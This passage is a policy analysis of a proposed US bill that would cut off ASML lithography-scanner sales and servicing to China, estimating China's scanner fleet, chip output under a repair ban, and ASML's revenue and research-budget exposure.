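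A cut-off would also affect memory, because CXMT prints its DRAM on ASML machines. CSIS expects that an abrupt end to deliveries or servicing would reduce output at both CXMT and the storage chipmaker YMTC. CXMT is trying to expand HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. HBM takes only about 9% of CXMT's DRAM wafers, so the company could protect it by making less memory for phones and computers. That would leave less memory for buyers outside China, where CSIS warns that lost Chinese output would worsen an existing shortage.

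### Counting ASML's machines in China

Published counts of ASML's machines in China range from about 300 to 1,400, partly because they cover different equipment.

The larger number comes from Shen Bo, who ran ASML's business in China. In November 2023 he gave a total of around 1,400 DUV lithography and metrology machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). Metrology machines measure patterns but don't print them. Tom's Hardware presumed that fewer than 600 of the 1,400 were lithography machines, and many of those would have been dry scanners for older chips.

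IO+ gave the figure of more than 300 machines in October 2026. It calls them DUV machines but most likely means immersion scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's immersion fleet at "several hundred", and the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says China has imported "hundreds" of immersion machines from the Netherlands.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 | November 2023 | ASML's DUV scanners and metrology machines |
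| Fewer than 600 | November 2023 | ASML's scanners alone, as a guess |
| More than 300 | October 2026 | Probably immersion scanners alone |
| About 90 | 2024 | Immersion scanners bought in that year |

Fedasiuk and Torres reach the last figure by applying China's 70% share of immersion sales to the 129 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2024. China spent about $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* gives a price of nearly $90 million per immersion scanner, so that sum would have bought about 145 of them if China had bought nothing else. Up to half of the fleet may therefore be less than three years old, which would help it keep running for a time without proper servicing.

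### From scanners to wafers

None of these counts shows how many scanners make AI chips. A simple formula gives a rough idea:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × 720 × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

A 30-day month has 720 hours. "Exposures per wafer" is the number of times each wafer passes through an immersion scanner before it is finished.

Suppose a factory has 20 machines that each expose 200 wafers an hour and run 80% of the time. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the factory can process 57,600 wafers a month. If lost servicing cuts uptime to 60%, it can process 43,200.

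Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of the scanners China mostly buys at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. They also say that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a DUV factory has to repeat a dozen or so of them two to four times. That makes 92 to 116 exposures, with a midpoint of 104. But a factory can print the coarser layers on dry machines, so the number on immersion scanners should be lower. Uptime at Chinese factories isn't public, so the 80% and 60% figures are assumptions.

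| Case, with 20 machines | Wafers per hour | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers a month at 80% uptime | At 60% uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 200 | 40 | 57,600 | 43,200 |
| Sourced speed | 275 | 40 | 79,200 | 59,400 |
| Sourced speed, every exposure on an immersion machine | 275 | 104 | 30,500 | 22,800 |

In each case, 20 machines could process more wafers than Nikkei's estimate of China's total advanced output. Real factories process fewer, because scanners sit idle until wafers arrive and run slowly on difficult layers. Even so, China probably uses only tens of its 300 or more immersion scanners to make advanced logic chips, while the rest make memory and older kinds of chip.

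Fedasiuk and Torres similarly calculate that the 90 or so scanners bought in 2024 could alone make several million 7-nanometre wafers, apparently per year. That assumes the machines run almost nonstop, but even a quarter of that output would exceed Nikkei's figure. If scanners are that plentiful, other things must be holding SMIC back, such as yield or a lack of good etching and measuring tools.

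The drop from 80% to 60% uptime cuts wafer output by a quarter, whatever the other inputs are. The loss of working dies may be larger, because a badly maintained scanner loses precision. If yield on the Ascend dies also fell from 35% to 25%, each wafer would have 29% fewer good dies, and the factory's output of working dies would fall by 46%.

### What servicing involves

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk. Dassen confirmed in July 2024 that ASML had employees inside its Chinese customers' plants, TrendForce reported.

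Much of the work is on parts that wear out. The laser uses up its gas and its electrodes erode, so engineers have to replace its main chamber regularly. Ultraviolet light slowly damages lenses and mirrors. The surface that holds the wafer wears down, and the parts that keep the water in place under the lens need cleaning and eventually replacing. Pumps, sensors and circuit boards fail less predictably. After most repairs, engineers have to recalibrate the scanner before it can align patterns to within a couple of nanometres.

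Nobody outside ASML seems to know how long the fleet would last without this work. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, predicts that the immersion fleet would degrade significantly in a year. It bases this on one expert's statement that the machines need ASML's maintenance about every six months, but missing two rounds wouldn't necessarily stop a scanner. FDD Action is less pessimistic, saying that the bill could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years".

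The closest precedent came in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew from China's advanced factories. SMIC's advanced production grew afterwards, so losing a supplier's engineers doesn't necessarily stop a factory. But SMIC could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and Chinese companies already made passable substitutes for many American tools. They have no comparable substitute for an immersion scanner.

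### What China could do without ASML

China would keep most of the engineers who repair ASML's machines. ASML hires its field engineers for China locally, and ChinaTalk expects them to go on fixing the same machines for higher pay if the company leaves. They would lose access to ASML's software, its diagnostic help and the specialists it sometimes sends from the Netherlands, which would hinder repairs of unusual faults more than routine work.

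Parts are a harder problem. The laser may be among the easier parts to replace, since Japan's Gigaphoton and China's RSLaser compete with Cymer, while the projection lens has no such alternative supplier. But ChinaTalk found it unclear whether the bill would stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from supplying lasers for a scanner that ASML could no longer service.

Chinese factories have some experience getting parts from sources other than ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* cites a Financial Times report that SMIC and others have fitted older ASML scanners with wafer stages, optics and sensors from third parties. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled outside China, and independent engineers installed them. The upgrades were meant to improve overlay and speed, which is more ambitious than keeping a machine at its original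 standard. The report doesn't show how well they work.

Factories can also stockpile parts before the bill's deadline. Dutch controls cover parts made specially for the restricted scanners, but not parts in general. Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, complained that the Dutch government had no control over one such trade, according to 3DTested's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*. But running out of a single part can stop a scanner, and no factory can predict exactly which circuit board will fail in 2029.

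When a part runs out, a factory can take it from another scanner. This could work for a long time because the fleet is so much larger than AI chips require. Suppose 40 scanners make advanced logic chips and each needs a tenth of another machine in parts every year. Together they would use up four scanners a year, or 40 in a decade, out of more than 300. Stripping machines helps most with parts that fail at random and least with parts that wear out steadily, like laser chambers, because the donor machine's parts will be worn too. Parts from an older model also may not fit a newer one.

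These measures would largely hurt other industries. A factory that makes chips for cars or household appliances might lose its scanner so that SMIC could keep making Ascend chips. The Chinese government may well accept that loss, but it would still be damaging, and the bill's supporters can reasonably count it as a result of the ban.

### Would a repair ban encourage copying?

Critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers cut off from ASML could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have, IO+ reports. ASML wants to keep repairing those scanners partly because sensitive information could leak if Chinese companies took over the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*.

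In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a claim that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML DUV machine while taking it apart to study it, and had to ask ASML for help. If the story is true, the engineers couldn't put the machine back together, which suggests that copying is hard. But they also risked offending a supplier they needed, and a ban would remove that reason for caution.

A ban would also make working scanners more valuable, because China could no longer replace them. Factories would have good reason to protect them and would be more likely to give engineers broken ones to study. CNAS argues that China has few high-end lithography engineers and would have to choose between maintaining old tools and developing new ones. That is a fair point in the short run, but after some years of making spare parts for ASML scanners, the same engineers would know more about building their own,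 so the effect could reverse.

A repair ban would therefore probably speed up copying somewhat. The extra knowledge would help most with stages, sensors and lasers, which engineers can measure and test, and least with lenses.

### New sales and repairs, after two years and after ten

The bill would restrict new machines and repairs, but the two restrictions would affect production at different speeds. The table assumes that allies enforce both and that the Chinese government prioritizes AI chips.

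| Measure | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new immersion scanners | Little effect on AI chips; slower growth in memory and older chips | A serious limit on growth, unless Chinese scanners are good enough by then |
| Ban on repairs | Lower uptime and yield, with most losses outside AI chips | A much smaller fleet, unless China can make the parts |
| Both | Much the same as a ban on repairs alone | AI chips compete with everything else for the scanners that still work |

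A sales ban would do little at first because China has already bought more scanners than its advanced factories use. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* argues that a fully enforced export ban on immersion machines would "effectively cripple" large-scale production of leading-edge logic chips in China. That seems too strong for a ban on sales alone, at least in this decade. China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years. At the rates calculated earlier for 80% uptime, the extra 80,000 would take about 20 to 53 scanners, which China could supply from those it bought in 2024. Some of TrendForce's sources mention a further 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, which would take about 130 to 330 scanners. To meet that target, China would have to buy many more machines or divert much of its fleet from other kinds of chip.

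A repair ban could reduce output sooner, though not immediately. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, compared with three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei would still be delivering chips already in production, so its customers would not see the first losses for much of a year.

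Even a large early loss would barely change China's competition with the United States. If Huawei lost a quarter of its 2026 output, China would have 220,000 fewer H100-equivalents, as many as Nvidia produces in three or four days. The loss would matter more to Chinese AI companies, which can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips and already have too little computing power.

Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that the repair ban matters more than the sales ban, because without servicing the whole fleet becomes "a depreciating asset". The argument is strong over a ten-year period, but the effect depends heavily on how fast scanners fail. If one in eight fails for good each year, a fleet of 300 shrinks to 230 after two years and 79 after ten. If one in four fails each year, it shrinks to 169 and then 17. The repair ban also depends on the sales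 ban, because otherwise China could replace the scanners that failed.

China's AI chip production could depend much more on the fleet by 2030 than it does now. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's memory makers expand so fast that Huawei can produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. If its chips still needed as much silicon per unit of computing power as the Ascend 950, they would take 80,000 to 120,000 logic wafers a month, which would occupy about 20 to 80 scanners. The HBM would take another 600,000 memory wafers a month. If each needed ten immersion exposures, which is only a guess, they would occupy about 50 scanners running at the illustration's speed and uptime.

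AI chips would then need about 70 to 130 scanners in all. Four years into a cut-off, China would have about 176 scanners left if one in eight failed each year, and about 95 if one in four did. At the lower failure rate, China could still reach the optimistic case by taking scanners from most other kinds of chip, but at the higher rate it would probably miss it unless Chinese-made machines made up the shortfall.

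This timing is a problem for the bill's supporters, whose case is strongest if the next few years of AI matter most. A cut-off would reduce China's computing power relatively little in those years, when memory is scarce and China's existing scanners are fairly new. The reduction would be far larger in the early 2030s, but by then China may be making usable scanners of its own.

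## What ASML would lose without China

Opponents of the MATCH Act say it would weaken the West's leading supplier. Every advanced chip factory outside China depends on ASML's next machines, and ASML pays for their development out of today's sales. China provides about a fifth of those sales. While the AI boom lasts, ASML could lose all its Chinese sales and still earn more than it did in 2025. But its DUV business would suffer badly, because China accounts for about half of DUV sales.

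### A smaller share of a bigger total

Reports often confuse China's share of ASML's machine sales with its share of all sales, which include servicing and upgrades. For 2025, Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China at 33% of "total sales", but Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts it at 33% of machine sales, down from 41% in 2024.

In 2024 China bought 41% of ASML's machines, worth €8.9 billion, and accounted for 36% of all its sales, or €10.2 billion. The difference of about €1.3 billion is roughly what China paid for servicing. Both percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from €1.0 billion to €1.5 billion.

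| Period | China's share of machine sales | China's share of all sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% (€2.2 billion) | 14% (€2.9 billion) |
| 2023 | 29% (€6.4 billion) | 26% (€7.3 billion) |
| 2024 | 41% (€8.9 billion) | 36% (€10.2 billion) |
| 2025 | 33% (€8.1 billion) | About 29% (€9.4 billion), if servicing stayed at its 2024 level |
| First half of 2026 | – | 16% (€2.9 billion) |
| 2026, ASML's forecast | – | 20% (€8.9 billion) |

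ASML's machine sales to China quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. According to heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML explains that it had "underserved" China before 2022 and built up a large backlog of Chinese orders. During the worldwide chip shortage, it couldn't make enough machines for everyone. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it had machines to spare for China, whose share of sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third.

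Fear of the curbs probably added to the rush, since the Dutch licence requirement took effect that September. Dassen has dismissed the idea that Chinese customers were stockpiling, because the machines ASML shipped are in working factories, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. But those factories could still have bought the machines years earlier than they otherwise would have.

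According to Taipei Times (2025), Dassen told investors in October 2025 that ASML had been through "a very high cycle in China" and expected "more reasonable business" in 2026. China's share has fallen, but mostly because customers elsewhere are buying more. On the figures above, sales to China fall by only about 5% in 2026, while sales to the rest of the world grow by about half.

The Straits Times put China at roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half. To reach the forecast 20% for the year, net sales to China would have to double in the second half, to about €6 billion. Chinese factories may be buying ahead of the MATCH Act, though ASML's total sales are also rising steeply. Forecasts for China have been unreliable. In July 2025 ASML expected a share of around 25% for that year, and the result was higher on either measure.

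### The quoted losses

Press reports usually say $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue is at risk, and IO+ gives a figure of up to $9 billion for all Chinese sales. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* converts €32.7 billion to $39 billion, a rate of about $1.19 to the euro. At that rate, the €1.3 billion estimated above is about $1.5 billion, at the top of the range for service revenue.

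The $9 billion figure looks out of date. Until July, ASML forecast sales of €36 billion to €40 billion for the year, and $9 billion (about €7.5 billion) was a fifth of that. ASML now forecasts €44 billion to €45 billion, a fifth of which is about $10.6 billion.

But the MATCH Act wouldn't stop all of these sales, since ASML could still sell dry DUV scanners to factories the bill doesn't cover. At nearly $90 million each, the 90 or so immersion machines that Fedasiuk and Torres think China bought in 2024 would make up about three-quarters of that year's machine sales to China. If the mix is similar in 2026, the possible losses are roughly these:

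| What ASML loses | Sales per year | Share of its 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing and upgrades only | €1.3 billion | 3% |
| Servicing, upgrades and immersion machines | €7.0 billion | 16% |
| Everything in China | €8.9 billion | 20% |

The bill's direct effect would fall between the last two rows, or slightly below both figures if the Commerce Department licensed routine repairs. Chinese retaliation could push it towards the last row.

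### The research budget

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*, and is on course to spend about €5 billion in 2026. It expects to keep about 56% of this year's sales as gross profit, the money left after production costs. If Chinese sales earn the average margin, losing all of them would cost ASML about €5 billion of gross profit a year, about as much as its entire research budget.

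That comparison overstates the danger, because ASML has so much other income. Without China, it would still sell about €35.6 billion in 2026, more than its total sales in 2025. Its operating income, the profit after research and overheads, would be around €13 billion instead of €18 billion, still above the €11.3 billion it made in 2025. ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, nearly twice what it spent on research, so it could cut dividends and share buybacks long before it had to cut engineers.

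The same loss would have hurt much more in 2024, because China was buying heavily while demand elsewhere was weak. It would have cut operating income from €9.0 billion to about €3.8 billion. ASML could still have funded its research, but with little to spare. Part of China's value to ASML is that it sometimes buys when other customers don't, and that benefit is hard to measure in a boom year.

ASML might also spend less on DUV research if that business shrank. It is still developing new immersion and dry scanners, but it would have less reason to fund them if it lost half its DUV customers. EUV research would be safer because ASML has no EUV customers in mainland China.

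### Who would buy the freed machines

ASML ended 2025 with unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, more than a year's sales, and demand has risen since. ASML (2026) said that by July it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at's *Chip-Ausrüster ASML mit Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). ASML's contract liabilities, mostly advance payments from customers, rose from €3.37 billion to €9.3 billion between January and October, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

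Customers are queuing until 2028, but the queue is longest for EUV machines, which China can't buy, so ASML can't count on selling China's machines to someone else. ASML's EUV sales in 2025 were €11.6 billion, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, which leaves about €12.9 billion for all its other machines. China bought 63% of those, and its share in 2026 is probably still close to half.

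Cancelling a Chinese order for an immersion scanner doesn't let ASML build another EUV machine. Some engineers and cleanroom space could move to EUV production, but the two machines use different optics and light sources, and Zeiss can't quickly convert a lens workshop to make mirrors.

So ASML would have to find other DUV buyers for the freed machines. Of the 130 or so immersion scanners ASML will ship in 2026, about 75 go to China on the estimates above, which leaves 55 for everyone else. Other customers would have to more than double their purchases to take them all, and triple them in 2027, when ASML plans to make 30% more.

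Chipmakers outside China would certainly take some of the DUV machines that China could no longer buy. Factories that add EUV machines also need more DUV machines for their coarser layers, and Fouquet says the newest memory chips need more immersion steps. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to grow by 75% this year. 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports that the planned expansion of EUV and immersion output falls short of demand, and that customers expect shortages until at least 2028. But some of that immersion demand is Chinese and would disappear with the ban. Makers of older chips outside China were still buying little in 2025. The advanced factories would also want newer models than those China buys, so ASML would have to change what it builds.

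If other customers took half of the freed immersion machines, which seems possible but optimistic, ASML's net loss would fall from €7.0 billion to about €4.2 billion a year, or 9% of its 2026 sales. Other customers cannot replace the lost servicing income, because it comes from machines already in China.

### Chinese scanners abroad

A ban could cost ASML more over time if it gave China's toolmakers a market of their own. ASML sells about €7.6 billion worth of machines to China a year. If a Chinese company won half of that business and spent the same share of its sales on research as ASML does, its research budget would be about €550 million, an eighth of ASML's. More importantly, it would sell enough machines to find their faults and bring down its costs, and could then offer them abroad at low prices.

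Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that the market could change significantly as Chinese lithography becomes more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The same week, Fouquet said China's lithography companies were no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). By his own argument, they would lack motivation for as long as ASML can deliver. But his claim that they have made little progress is hard to reconcile with the reports that Aishengna has begun production.

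Even a good Chinese scanner would have few buyers outside China at first. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States bought 59% of ASML's machines in 2025 and China bought 33%, which leaves 8%, or about €2 billion, for all other countries. Washington would press South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, many of which depend on American customers, not to buy Chinese scanners. Japan and Europe, which account for some of the remaining 8%, might also refuse to buy them. The opportunities would be in countries that are only starting to build chip factories, mostly for older chips.

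A lower price might not be enough to win those orders. A scanner that exposes half as many wafers has to cost less than half as much to compete, because the factory needs two of them, with twice the floor space and more staff. For coarse layers, which need less precision, a heavily subsidised Chinese machine could be cheap enough. ASML and Nikon would then lose sales of dry scanners first, and Canon could lose sales of some of its older types.

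The greater risk to ASML may be that Chinese factories with cheap domestic scanners could undersell chipmakers in Taiwan, Europe or Southeast Asia, which would then buy fewer machines from ASML. Zhang reports that the value of China's chip exports rose by 104% in the first eight months of 2026. But the average price per chip rose by 96%, so the number of chips grew by only about 4%. Because the increase comes mostly from this year's high prices, it is weak evidence that Chinese factories are driving out others.

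### If ASML will lose the market anyway

Moolenaar replies that Beijing will push ASML out of China whatever Congress does. If he's right, a ban costs ASML only the sales it would have made before then, but these could still be large. Suppose its Chinese sales would otherwise have shrunk steadily from €8.9 billion a year to nothing. The ban would then cost ASML €22 billion in sales if the decline took five years, and about €45 billion if it took ten. At this year's margin, the gross profit on those sales would pay for two and a half years of research in the first case and five years in the second.

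Moolenaar could answer that ASML doesn't need the money, and for now its accounts support him. They support the bill's critics on a different point, since a company that expects to lose a customer has every reason to keep selling to it while it can. Whether Washington should allow those sales depends on what China does with the machines, which the accounts don't cover. The accounts also can't settle whether Moolenaar is right that ASML will inevitably lose China's business. China's purchases have held up well so far, but even if it plans to stop buying from ASML, it may buy just as much until its own machines work.

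ASML says it will update its long-term forecasts for investors on 10 June 2027. In November 2024 it forecast annual revenue of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, and it now expects to reach the bottom of that range this year. If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December with the 150-day deadline for the Dutch government, that deadline would fall eleven days before the update.
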